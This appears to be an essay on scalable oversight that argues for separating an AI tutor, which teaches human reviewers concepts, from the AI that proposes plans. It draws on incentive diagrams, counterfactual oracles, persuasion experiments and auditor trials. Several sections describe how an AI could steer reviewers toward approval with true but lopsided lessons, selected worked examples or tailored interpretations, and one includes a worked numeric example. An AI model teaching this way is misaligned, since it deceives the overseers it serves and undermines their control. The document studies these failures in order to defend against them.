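# Separating the AI that teaches concepts from the AI that proposes plans

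## What it means to separate the tutor from the proposer

Separating the tutor from the proposer is a safeguard for when people must accept or reject a plan from an AI more capable than they are. One AI, the proposer, produces the plan. A different AI, the tutor, teaches the reviewers (the people who decide) the concepts they need to judge it. The tutor is meant to have no stake in their decision, so neither approval nor rejection should increase its reward or advance its aims.

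The problem is part of scalable oversight, the term *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses for supervising AI systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. The paper lists several candidate methods, including simply questioning the AI, holding debates before a human judge, and having AI write critiques. In all of these, a person has to weigh arguments. If the arguments depend on an idea the person doesn't know, someone has to teach it to them first, and the obvious teacher is the AI that wrote the plan, because it already has the idea.

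### Why a familiar summary may not be enough

People and machines categorize the world differently, and the difference matters most where the machine is more capable. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) gives the example of AlphaGo, a Go-playing AI, and its 37th move in the second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised top players and AlphaGo won, but nobody has yet identified the general pattern behind the move. People can sometimes learn such concepts. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), four chess grandmasters learned some from the chess AI AlphaZero. One test of whether a person has learned a concept, from *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), is whether they can predict how it applies to examples they have not seen, such as a new board position.

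People may approve a bad plan because they lack the concept they would need to see what is wrong with it. The Alignment Research Center's report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021) describes a thought experiment in which an AI guards a diamond in a vault and people judge its actions from camera footage. The AI could use a fact about transistors that no person knows to tamper with the system under conditions that look innocuous, and the footage would still show the diamond. More patience would not help the people watching, because they could not think of the idea they would need to check. Some formal work sets this difficulty aside. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), for example, proves results about when an AI's answers are honest, but explicitly assumes that the developers and the AI agree on which variables exist.

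Hewitt and colleagues grant that it may be possible to describe any concept in existing vocabulary, but they say the description may be long and cumbersome, and that people cannot easily combine it with other ideas the way they combine words. The proposer might therefore be able to explain its plan to the approving panel in ordinary words, but a description long enough to convey a new concept is already a lesson, and somebody has to decide what goes into it.

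A worse problem is that a short summary can be wrong without looking wrong. When an AI's concept has no close human counterpart, explaining it in the nearest human terms may misrepresent the AI's reasoning, as *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warns. Researchers who work on explaining AI behaviour have therefore concluded that the AI may have to teach. *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm* (2021) suggests borrowing methods from tutoring software, and *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) calls for systems that can teach their users new concepts. In both proposals, the system that needs explaining also does the teaching.

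### Why plans differ from proofs

In mathematics, a proof can be checked without teaching anyone the concepts behind it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. There are so many steps that the checking is generally done by a computer, which doesn't need to understand the argument. The AI company Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines of Lean, a language for writing such proofs, but nobody had to follow them all to check it. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026) reports that its author had to borrow a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory to run the code.

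People still have to check which statement the computer proved. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and zero cubed plus zero cubed equals zero cubed. In the version that the company Axiom Math proved, the statement of a much larger theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most irregular of these groups.

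So even in mathematics people need some concepts, but only enough to read the statement. They need more to judge a plan, because "this is a good plan for the region" has no formal statement. A computer can confirm that a budget adds up or that a power line stays under its rated load. But whether the plan is worth having depends on forecasts, on how much reliability the region will pay for, and on risks that somebody first has to recognise.

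### One AI in both roles

Suppose a regional authority has to rebuild its electricity grid and asks an AI for plans. Before the reviewers vote, an inspector runs each plan through simulated faults and gives them pages of accurate readings. The reviewers cannot tell which patterns in the readings indicate a grid that will keep working through a storm and which indicate one that will black out half the region, because doing so requires a concept that the AI learned in training and they lack.

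Now suppose one AI both writes the plan and teaches the concept, and there are two sound ways to read the report: by how quickly the grid settles after a fault, or by how far a disturbance spreads before it settles. (Engineers know both ideas, which stand in here for concepts that would take longer to explain.) Under this plan the grid settles fast, but disturbances spread far, so the report looks reassuring to reviewers who were taught to look at speed and worrying to those who were taught to look at spread. The AI teaches speed correctly, and the reviewers approve the plan.

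The AI also chooses how to teach. Reviewers learn a pattern from worked examples, so if the AI selects past grids that resemble its own plan and happened to do well, the reviewers will count more readings as safe. A quiz on unseen reports would not detect either choice, because the reviewers would sort new reports by settling speed competently. The AI does not need to intend to deceive for this to happen. If training rewards approval, it reinforces whichever lessons tend to come before approvals.

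Language models already do something like this with facts. Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, gave 12 model configurations 160 invented decisions, each with three facts in favour and three against, all true within the scenario. Every model wrote one summary under neutral instructions and another for an institution with a goal, such as raising enrolment. The goal barely affected which facts appeared, and the gap in coverage between favourable and adverse facts never widened by more than about three percentage points. But in all 12 configurations, the favourable facts came earlier and the wording tilted towards the goal. For example, "a maximum cost of $8,900" might become "just $8,900". On a scale where each fact's presentation scores from −1 (against the goal) to 1 (in its favour), the average tilt ranged from 0.15 to 0.30. The study measured only the text, so it doesn't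 show how much the tilt would change readers' decisions.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-4o argue for conspiracy theories that participants were unsure about. About nine in ten of the theories were false. When the model was free to lie, it raised belief by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. Instructing it to use only accurate arguments cut the effect by nearly two-thirds, to 4.6 points. About 6% of its checkable claims were still plainly false under that instruction, so we can't be certain that true statements account for all of the remaining effect.

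There is also evidence that persuaders seldom mislead people without telling them outright falsehoods. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), humans and language models tried to steer people's answers to questions, and only 51 of 3,563 conversations contained misleading statements but no outright false ones. Some cases may have been missed, because judges agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other category. The AI in the grid case would also have its facts checked more closely, so it would be under more pressure to give lessons that are true but lopsided.

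### A stake, an honest error and an inherited slant

A tutor can give a bad lesson without gaining from it. Three different faults can produce the same bad lesson about settling speed, and each needs a different remedy.

In the grid case as described so far, the problem is that the AI has a stake in whether its advice is accepted. K. Eric Drexler explains in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that rejected advice produces no results, so an AI optimised for results has a reason to get its advice accepted and will tend to distort its estimates of costs, benefits and risks to that end. He proposes optimising the advice instead for how well things would go *if* the client took it. That value does not depend on how likely the client is to accept, so the adviser gains nothing by persuading them.

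A tutor with nothing to gain can still be mistaken. It may teach settling speed because it wrongly treats spread as barely relevant. Bowman and colleagues studied people working with an assistant of roughly this kind, which made frequent mistakes on exam and reading questions but got no reward for having any particular answer accepted. People who questioned the assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than it did, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The results rest on only eight participants, but they suggest that people can work around an unreliable assistant. The participants could ask again, compare answers and use what they already knew. A reviewer who knows a concept only from the tutor's lesson has much less to compare that lesson with.

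An inherited slant is a consistent bias that a model picks up in training and that doesn't depend on the verdict at hand. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) documents one in AI models from China that handle images and text. Their state-aligned answers mostly replaced the expected account with a different one, in confident, on-topic prose. A simple detector that caught 73% of outright refusals caught only 4.6% of these reframed answers. The models used nearly the same mix of strategies in Chinese and English. Well-meant training can also produce a slant. According to *Eliciting latent knowledge*, if the people who label the training examples make a mistake, training favours a model that copies the mistake over one that reports what it knows. A grid tutor trained on engineers' past judgements could therefore teach their blind spots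 back to them.

One way to tell the faults apart is to imagine reversing the tutor's reward, so that it gains when plans are rejected. Lessons shaped by the tutor's stake would change, while errors and inherited slants would remain. Removing the stake therefore fixes only the faults that the stake causes. An inherited slant can itself become a stake, though, if training has left the tutor with a preference for a particular outcome, such as large central power stations, and the tutor picks lessons to bring that outcome about.

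### The three separations

There are three ways to keep the tutor apart from the proposer, and an authority could use them together.

With a fixed curriculum, the tutor writes the lessons and the authority locks them before anyone proposes a plan. This prevents tailoring, because nobody can choose to teach settling speed to make a particular plan look good when that plan does not exist yet. However, the lessons may miss a concept that matters only for the plan that is later proposed.

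Blinding means not telling the tutor which plan is under review. Like a fixed curriculum, it guards against lessons tailored to the plan, but it suits cases where reviewers need live teaching and answers to their questions. The tutor may know that the subject is electricity grids, but not whether a lesson on spreading disturbances would help or hurt the plan, unless someone's question reveals the plan. Neither blinding nor a fixed curriculum protects against a tutor that gains from approvals in general, because such a tutor can teach lenient standards that favor every plan.

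An independently trained tutor has, as far as possible, different weights (the numbers a model learns in training), training data, developer and reward from the proposer. This is meant to reduce the errors and slants they share. If both learned from the same data that spread hardly matters, a locked curriculum will still leave spread out. An independent tutor can still be wrong, but it is less likely to make the same mistakes as the proposer, so reviewers have a chance of noticing that the lesson and the plan don't fit together. Independent training may also leave the tutor without a concept the plan depends on.

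### Where the tutor fits in Drexler's scheme

Dividing the work among several AI systems is an established proposal, and Drexler's version is the closest to this one. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* models the division on how human organisations handle large projects. AI models compete to propose and criticise plans. People choose a plan, advised by AI systems that compete to identify problems and discuss the options. Specialised agents then carry out the plan in limited steps, while other systems monitor the work and report back. Drexler adds that collusion between such systems would be easy to disrupt if they are diverse enough. His more recent *Framework for a Hypercapable World* keeps the same division.

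The scheme does not specify a separate tutor. The advisers come closest, since part of their job is to clarify trade-offs, but advisers and critics have to see the plan to comment on it. A tutor does not, so an authority can hide the plan from the tutor or fix its lessons in advance. Critics also depend on someone having taught the reviewers the relevant concepts. In the grid case, a critic could point out the far-spreading disturbances, but reviewers who had learned only about settling speed could not weigh that objection against the proposer's reply.

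In an essay on what he calls open agencies, Drexler takes a simpler approach to plans that people cannot follow, writing that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection. This is a prudent default, but the authority would lose any good plan that rests on an unfamiliar concept, and the rule favours proposers that are good at explaining, which is the skill that caused the problem. Drexler also stresses that the scheme describes roles and relationships, so one large model could in principle fill any or all of the roles. Adding a tutor would change little if the authority gave the job to another copy of the proposer, with the same training and the same reward for approval.

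## Finding and removing the tutor's stake in the verdict

A tutor that runs as a separate model can still gain from an approval, for instance if its operator earns a fee when a plan goes ahead. To remove the tutor's stake, an authority first has to find every way the tutor could gain or lose from the verdict.

One way to find the tutor's stake is to imagine two futures that are identical until the reviewers vote to approve the grid plan in one and reject it in the other. The authority lists everything that differs afterwards, such as payments, contracts, training data and what gets built. It then traces the effects of each difference until they end or reach the tutor's reward, its weights, its continued use, or an outcome it has learned to favour.

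### Five routes and what would cut them

Rewarding the tutor for approvals is the most direct way to give it a stake in the verdict, and a developer can do this by accident. Suppose reviewers rate the lessons after the vote and the developer trains the tutor on the ratings. People who have just approved a plan they like will probably rate the lessons highly, so training will reinforce whatever the tutor taught them. To prevent this, the developer has to keep the verdict, and anything people record after it, out of the tutor's training.

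The tutor can also acquire a stake in the verdict by sharing weights with the proposer, because every reward the proposer gets for an approval then changes the tutor too. Separate weights prevent this from then on, but a tutor that began as a copy of the proposer keeps what it learned before the split. The authority would therefore also need to know what the proposer's training had rewarded up to that point.

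The operator's revenue matters because the operator can retrain the tutor or change its instructions. A company that sells both the tutor and the proposer may lose a customer if reviewers keep rejecting the proposer's plans. The authority can pay the operator a flat fee, agreed before anyone proposes a plan. It can also exclude operators that sell the proposer or would win contracts under the plan.

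Choosing which tutors to keep using can favour lenient ones even if nobody pays for approvals. If the authority tries ten tutors and renews the ones that reviewers liked best, it will tend to keep those that made plans easy to approve. This happens even if the tutors have no aims and never learn from the verdict. The problem is worse if the proposer's developer can choose the tutor. Fixed terms, random assignment from a pool, and renewal based on a test unrelated to any pending plan would prevent this.

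The tutor's stake is hardest to remove when it comes from the plan's effects. The tutor may have learned to prefer one kind of plan in training, or the plan may provide cheap electricity to the data centre that runs the tutor. Neither involves a payment, so an auditor would find nothing in the accounts. The authority can keep a tutor away from plans that affect the tutor's own operation. If the stake is a learned preference, the authority can only look for a tutor that lacks it or hide from the tutor which plan would satisfy it.

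### Checking a reward scheme with a diagram

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives an exact test for the routes that run through reward. It uses causal influence diagrams, which represent a decision problem as nodes joined by arrows. Each node stands for the agent's decision, some fact about the world, or the agent's utility (the quantity it tries to maximise). Arrows run from causes to effects and never form a loop, and an arrow into the decision shows what the agent knows when it chooses. In the tutor's diagram, the decision is which lesson to give. The lesson affects what reviewers understand, which affects the verdict, which affects what gets built. The reward scheme determines which of these nodes have an arrow to the utility.

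An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if influencing X is a means to higher utility. The definition compares E[U], the agent's expected utility under an optimal policy, with E[U(X_d)], its expected utility under the same policy if X alone took the value it would have had under some other decision d. The incentive exists if the two differ for every optimal policy, given what the agent observes.

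Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows this incentive exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility. If no such chain passes through the verdict, a tutor that maximises its reward has no reason to steer the verdict, whatever the probabilities and rewards are. If there is a chain, the incentive may still be weak or absent in a particular case, because the arrows don't show how strong an effect is. The test also depends on a correct diagram. If an operator's secret fee is left out of the diagram, the analysis will miss it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) points out that different training methods can lead to different diagrams, so a developer can compare reward schemes on paper.

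**Reward for approval.** The tutor earns one point if reviewers approve. Suppose they approve 80% of the time after a lesson on settling speed and 30% of the time after a lesson on how far disturbances spread. The best policy is to teach speed, which earns 0.8 points on average. Now suppose the tutor still teaches speed, but reviewers approve at the rate they would have after the lesson on spread, with all else unchanged. The average drops to 0.3. Because the averages differ, the tutor has an instrumental control incentive on the verdict, and the diagram has the matching chain from lesson to understanding to verdict to reward.

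**The authority can reward the tutor for reviewers' accuracy on settled cases.** Reviewers sort readings from, say, 40 existing grids whose record in storms the authority already knows, and the tutor earns a point for each grid they sort correctly. The lesson shapes reviewers' understanding, which affects both their test answers and their verdict on the new plan, but only the test answers affect the reward. If the verdict alone changed to what another lesson would have produced, the reward would stay the same. The tutor still has an incentive to influence what reviewers understand, which is the purpose of a lesson.

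The side branch stays separate only if the test cases are settled. Suppose the authority plans to add the new grid to the test set once the grid has a record. A rejected grid never gets a record, so the verdict would affect which cases count towards the tutor's score.

The source of the correct answers also matters. Everitt and colleagues describe a system that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. It has an incentive to change users' opinions, because emotional users' clicks may be easier to predict. They propose rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model, which must predict what users would have clicked before the recommended posts influenced them. Similarly, the old grids' records should come from measurements, not from the judgement of people the tutor has taught.

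Rewarding accuracy also doesn't always favour one lesson over the other. If nearly all the old grids that settled quickly also kept disturbances local, both lessons would score about the same.

An oracle is an AI that only answers questions. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded only when nobody reads its answer. In occasional, random "erasure events", the system hides the answer from people, waits for the real outcome and scores the answer automatically. The rest of the time, the AI gets a reward of zero and shuts down before people read the answer.

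The reward is therefore I × S(F, o), where I is 1 when the answer is erased and 0 otherwise, F is the true value, o is the AI's answer, and S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)². With that rule, the best answer is the expected value of F in a world where nobody reads the answer. Persuading people earns nothing, because the reward is zero whenever someone reads the answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) diagrams this design with two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where they don't, and only the second has an arrow to the reward. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the world model that the AI plans with, so people don't have to give up any real answers.

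Armstrong and O'Rourke tested their design by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. A prediction that people read partly fulfilled itself, changing the profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company heading for a profit of 6 would make 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions were erased but not when people read them, because it was predicting the profit each company would make if nobody read the prediction.

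This flaw matters little if the question is how often grids with a certain reading fail in storms, because the forecast doesn't change the weather. The bigger difficulty is that when nobody reads a lesson, an automatic system can score its forecasts but can't observe whether its explanations would have helped reviewers. The scheme therefore suits the predictions in a lesson but gives the tutor no reason to explain them well.

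Questions about the new plan are even harder. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tries the treatment after an erasure. An authority is unlikely to build a grid just to score an answer it never read, though it could run a simulation or a small trial. The authority also couldn't ask a second AI to replace the erased answer, because the first AI might anticipate this, and its answer would then depend on how people respond to the second AI.

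### What a new reward leaves in place

Changing the reward removes an incentive, but it doesn't remove an aim the model has already learned. Everitt and colleagues define their incentive over optimal policies, and Armstrong and O'Rourke model the oracle as an agent that maximises reward. A trained model may instead pursue something that correlated with reward during training, and may keep pursuing it after the reward changes.

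Suppose a developer trains the grid tutor on approvals for a year and then switches to a flat reward, the same for every lesson. This removes the incentive from the diagram, but further training doesn't push the tutor away from its old habits, because no lesson now scores better than any other. Rewarding accuracy does push against those habits, but only where they lower the tutor's score on the settled cases. If the tutor has acquired the goal of getting approvals for their own sake, its utility is no longer the reward in the developer's diagram, and a correct diagram would again have a chain running through the verdict.

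### Telling reviewers about the stake

The authority could instead leave the stake in place and tell reviewers about it, which would be much cheaper. The evidence that disclosure protects people is weak. In an online experiment for *Narrative Persuasion* (2024), Barron and Fries assigned people to be investors or financial advisers. Both saw whether an invented company had succeeded or failed in each of the past ten years. They knew that it had changed its chief executive once and that its chance of success was constant under each one. The investor estimated the chance of success under the new chief executive, and did better financially the more accurate the estimate was.

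The adviser sent the investor a story made of three numbers: the year of the change, the chance of success before it and the chance after it. A random draw determined whether the adviser gained from a high estimate, a low one or an accurate one, and investors didn't know which incentive their adviser had. The adviser knew the true numbers in one version and only what the investor knew in another. In the second version, any influence had to come from how the investor read the shared data, which is also how a slanted lesson works. In both versions, advisers moved investors' estimates in the direction that paid the advisers.

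They did it partly by adjusting the details around the claim. Barron and Fries give the example of a company whose chance of success fell from 66% to 50% when its chief executive changed after year six. An adviser who wants a high estimate can move the change back to year three, so that more of the good years fall under the new chief executive, and claim that the chance rose from 33% to 72%.

In one round, investors chose between a human adviser's story and the true account of how the data arose, without knowing which was which. They picked the adviser's story 49% of the time. Ten years of data contain a lot of chance variation, so a story written after seeing the data can fit them better than the true account does.

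Barron and Fries then tried three ways of protecting investors from advisers who gained from a high or low estimate. Without protection, these investors' estimates were off by an average of 15.3 points on a 100-point scale.

| Change to the experiment | Change in average error |
|---|---|
| Investors learn what their adviser gains from | −0.7 points |
| Investors write down their own account of the data before hearing the adviser's | +0.5 points |
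| Advisers cannot see the data | −0.1 points |

None of these changes had an effect statistically distinguishable from zero. The last two only loosely resemble measures an authority might take with a tutor. Investors who wrote their own account first still heard the adviser afterwards, whereas the theory behind a fixed curriculum concerns lessons given before the evidence. Advisers who couldn't see the data still knew the true numbers and which way they wanted to sway the investors.

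Disclosure made investors more sceptical of honest messages as well as false ones, and about 30% of the messages from advisers with a stake were true. By the study's estimates, disclosure reduced the error by about 1.6 points when the adviser lied and increased it by about 2.4 points when the adviser told the truth. Only the difference between those two effects is statistically clear. Grid reviewers who know that the tutor gains from approvals have a reason to discount its lesson, but they still don't know that they are missing the idea of spread.

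A good rival story did restrain the advisers. In four more rounds, each human adviser competed with a computer that always gave the correct chance of success but supported it with details that either fitted the data well or were random. The human advisers could see the computer's story before writing their own. When its details fitted well, advisers with a stake wrote stories that fitted the data better and exaggerated less, and investors were 7.8 percentage points less likely to choose the human's story. A second tutor might restrain the first in the same way, but it would need to explain the evidence well, because giving the correct chance of success was not enough.

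In the experiment in *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps*, advisers considered deception no more acceptable with disclosure than without it, which is evidence against the worry that admitting an interest makes advisers feel freer to exaggerate. Disclosure may still be less effective when it comes late. *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026) found that false stories still substantially shaped beliefs after a retraction or correction, while false numbers had little or no lasting effect. Disclosing an interest is milder than retracting a claim, so reviewers who hear about the tutor's stake only after the lesson will probably keep much of what it taught them.

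A stronger warning might work better. *Narrative Persuasion 3* (Barron and Fries, 2025) is a registered follow-up in which the adviser has no private information, as in the version closest to a tutor's lesson. One group of investors learns the adviser's incentives. Another group learns them too and is explicitly warned that such advisers may bias their messages. The registry entry contains no results, and neither does Barron's website, which lists the original paper as under revision for the *American Economic Review* in 2026. With the planned 720 participants, the study has an 80% chance of detecting a 2.7-point fall in persuasion from a baseline of 4.8, so it could easily miss the effect of a warning that removed less than half of the persuasion.

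### Whether advisers behave differently without the stake

The original experiment by Barron and Fries also provides the cleanest evidence that the stake itself changes what advisers do, because each adviser's incentive was assigned at random. Advisers who gained from a high estimate claimed higher chances of success than those who gained from accuracy, and advisers who gained from a low estimate claimed lower ones. Investors ended up further from the truth when their adviser gained from a high or low estimate. The comparison goes slightly beyond removing a stake, though, because the neutral advisers were rewarded for accuracy, whereas a flat fee would have given them no reason to slant their estimates or to take care over them.

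A field trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a similar change in a real market. Industrial plants there had to submit yearly pollution audits, but they chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes how this rewarded leniency, since a plant could drop an auditor who reported bad news. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, which suggests that some auditors weren't taking all the measurements. Independent engineers repeated the measurements and found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit.

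The trial put about half of 473 plants, chosen at random, under a new system for two years. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central fund. The plant could no longer choose a lenient auditor, pay for a good report or threaten to hire someone else. This removed the auditors' equivalents of two of the tutor's routes to a stake in the verdict, which are reward for approval and continued use that depends on approval.

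Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. The improvement held when Duflo and colleagues compared the same auditing firms working under both systems at the same time, so it doesn't come from better auditors joining the new system. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they expected the regulator to get accurate reports.

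Removing the stake was only part of the treatment. The flat fee was 45,000 rupees, nearly twice the usual price and enough to pay for real measurements. Independent engineers rechecked a random 20% of the readings, and auditors knew this. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the rechecks, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half. Because the trial introduced these measures together, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment and central payment alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on each other. Without rechecks, for example, a plant could have bribed its assigned auditor.

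An authority copying this arrangement for AI tutors would need something like the rechecks, but lessons are harder to recheck than pollution readings. An engineer can measure the same chimney again, but checking a lesson's facts would not reveal a concept the tutor left out. Human auditors could also adjust to each plant's payment rules, while an AI tutor might carry habits from its earlier training into the new arrangement.

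Financial advisers who charge a flat fee offer another comparison, although the evidence is about how people respond to their advice. Schoar and Sun (2025), in *Financial Advice and Investor Beliefs*, showed people in the Boston area scripted videos in which actors recommended either cheap index funds or actively picking promising industries. The adviser mentioned earning a flat fee in some videos and a commission on sales in others. Viewers of the flat-fee version rated the advice 0.55 points higher on a nine-point scale, and their beliefs moved 0.77 points further towards it on a scale from −4 to +4. Because the scripts fixed the advice, the experiment did not test whether a flat fee makes advisers give better advice.

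The flat fee made the most difference to viewers who knew little about finance. The two recommendations persuaded these viewers about equally, although most academic research favours index funds for ordinary investors. More knowledgeable viewers changed their minds only towards index funds. Reviewers who lack a concept are in a similar position to the less knowledgeable viewers. If they hear that their tutor has nothing to gain, they will probably trust it more, and an honest mistake in its lesson will then do more harm.

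## Fixing the curriculum before plans are proposed

An authority can check whether a tutor has a stake in the verdict and still miss one. Fixing the curriculum in advance limits the damage, much as pre-registering a study does in science. Scientists who pre-register commit to a method of analysis before they see the data, so they can't pick whichever method gives the result they hoped for.

Locking the curriculum protects less than it seems to. In a simple version of the grid case, a tutor whose goal is approvals does slightly more harm with one locked lesson than with a lesson it writes after seeing the evidence.

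### Setting, locking and amending the lessons

The authority starts by setting the scope: what kinds of plan the reviewers will judge, what evidence they will see, and what they must decide. For the grid, the evidence might be the inspector's readings from simulated faults, and the reviewers might have to decide whether the network would keep working through a storm. The authority should set the scope itself, since anyone who can leave a subject out can keep reviewers ignorant of it. If the scope covers only the first few seconds after a fault at one substation, the tutor will never have to teach how disturbances spread.

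The tutor then writes the lessons, worked examples and quizzes. Outside engineers check them, and the authority tests them on existing grids whose storm record it already knows. The package should also include answers to predictable questions, because any answer the tutor gives live, after the plans arrive, is not part of the curriculum fixed beforehand.

Next the authority locks the package and records it. It can do this by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file that changes if anyone edits even one character. People who later receive the file can recompute the hash to confirm that nobody has edited the lessons. The hash doesn't reveal the contents, so the authority would publish it at once and release the lessons only after the plans are in. A proposer that could read the lessons earlier could design its plan around them. If it knew that reviewers would look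 only at settling speed, it could make the grid settle fast and neglect spread. The record should also include the tutor's version and instructions, everyone who contributed, and the drafts that the authority discarded, because a person who picks one lesson out of twenty shapes the curriculum even if they wrote none of them.

The authority invites plans only after that. But the curriculum has to be fixed before people know what the likely plan is. If everyone already knows that the only serious candidate is a handful of large power stations, a tutor can tailor its lessons to that plan a year before anyone submits it.

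Eventually a plan will depend on an idea that the curriculum lacks, so the authority should write a rule for late additions in advance. Under one possible rule, anyone may report a gap, including the proposer, but the proposer may not write the new lesson. The tutor writes it from a description of the topic, without seeing the plan. The authority tests the lesson on old grids and then teaches it to the reviewers of every plan under consideration. Reviewers record a verdict before the lesson and another after it. If the lesson alone turns a rejection into an approval, a second tutor writes its own lesson on the same topic, and the approval stands only if reviewers taught by the second tutor also approve the plan.

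A rule like this is slow, and the region will sometimes lose a good plan because of it. But without the rule, the tutor could go back to teaching while able to see the plan and the evidence as soon as anyone noticed a gap in the curriculum.

The main weakness of a fixed curriculum is that it omits concepts nobody foresaw. Such gaps can last for years, as in the handbook that US federal judges use for scientific evidence. Its third edition came out in September 2011 (Price, 2011, *Reference Manual On Scientific Evidence For Judges Updated*). The fourth followed in December 2025 and added guidance on artificial intelligence, computer science and climate science (Clark, 2026, *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process*). For the 14 years between them, judges with machine learning cases had no chapter on the subject. An authority could revise the curriculum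 every year, but it could add only concepts that somebody other than the proposer already has.

### When people accept a lesson

Economists have a theory of how someone can persuade people by interpreting evidence for them. In this theory a lesson is a *model*, which gives the probability of each possible piece of evidence in each possible state of the world. A lesson on grids, for instance, would include how often sound and unsound plans each produce a certain pattern of readings. The persuader can't change the evidence, only how people read it. The persuader's influence depends on when the lesson comes and on the rule people use to decide whether to accept it.

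Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, study lessons that come after the evidence. People start with a default way of reading it and switch to the persuader's lesson if that lesson explains the evidence at least as well. The measure is *fit*, the probability of the evidence under the lesson, averaged over what people believed beforehand. With two states it is

fit = P(sound) × P(evidence if sound) + P(unsound) × P(evidence if unsound).

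In one example, an entrepreneur's first two companies failed and the next three succeeded. An investor who starts with no idea of the entrepreneur's chance of success, and assumes it never changed, should put the next company's chance at 57%. A persuader suggests that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. This raises the estimate to 80%. The probability of the whole record is 1.7% if the chance never changed and 8.3% on the persuader's account. The investor adopts the persuader's account because it fits the record better, even if it is false.

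The rule does restrain persuaders somewhat. If a lesson makes the evidence look unsurprising, that evidence can't also justify a large change of mind. Schwartzstein and Sunderam point out that nobody could convince a basketball fan that a player will become a star because he made one free throw, since free throws often succeed and stars are rare.

In Ispano's *The perils of a coherent narrative* (2023), the persuader must give a single lesson before the evidence arrives. People know how common each state and each piece of evidence is, but not how often each piece of evidence occurs in each state. They accept any lesson that leaves the overall frequency of each piece of evidence unchanged. The lesson must also be coherent, meaning that for each state the probabilities of the possible pieces of evidence add up to 100%.

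*Tailored Stories* (Aina, 2024) also puts the lesson first but lets the persuader give several. Once the evidence arrives, people adopt whichever lesson makes that evidence most likely. Aina's example is a politician who tells voters before an election that the count is reliable, and also spreads a story that the election is rigged. Voters who expected the politician to win find the reliable count more plausible after a victory and the rigged election more plausible after a defeat. Either way, they conclude the politician is the rightful winner.

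### The grid case in numbers

Suppose 30% of the plans that reach the authority are sound. The inspector's report on each plan shows one of two patterns, labelled here "good" and "bad". Sound plans produce the good pattern 75% of the time, and unsound plans produce the bad pattern 75% of the time. The reviewers see the pattern but not its label, and depend on the tutor to learn what it means. They approve a plan if they think it has at least a 45% chance of being sound.

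Out of 1,000 plans, 300 are sound, and 225 of those get good reports while 75 get bad ones. Of the 700 unsound plans, 525 get bad reports and 175 get good ones. That makes 400 good reports and 600 bad ones.

With honest teaching, reviewers who see a good report put the chance that the plan is sound at 225/400, or 56%, and approve it. Reviewers who see a bad report put the chance at 75/600, or 12.5%, and reject it. They correctly approve 225 sound plans and correctly reject 525 unsound ones, so they are right about 75% of the 1,000 plans.

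Suppose instead that the tutor is trying to get plans approved and teaches after it has seen the report. If the report is good, the reviewers approve the plan anyway. If it is bad, the tutor teaches that all sound plans and half of the unsound ones produce bad reports. That would mean 300 + 350 = 650 bad reports per 1,000 plans, so the lesson's fit is 65%. The honest lesson's fit is only 60%, so under Schwartzstein and Sunderam's rule the reviewers switch to the tutor's lesson. They now put the chance that the plan is sound at 300/650, or 46%, and approve it. Under Ispano's rule, the lesson must keep the number of bad reports at 600, so the tutor teaches that they come from all 300 sound plans and 300 unsound ones. The reviewers then put the chance at 50% and again approve the plan. Under either rule, they approve every plan and are right only about the 30% that are sound.

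If the authority holds the tutor to one early lesson, the tutor can no longer win approval in both cases. Ispano shows that under a single coherent lesson, the beliefs after the two reports, weighted by how often each occurs, must average out to the starting belief:

0.6 × (belief after a bad report) + 0.4 × (belief after a good report) = 0.3.

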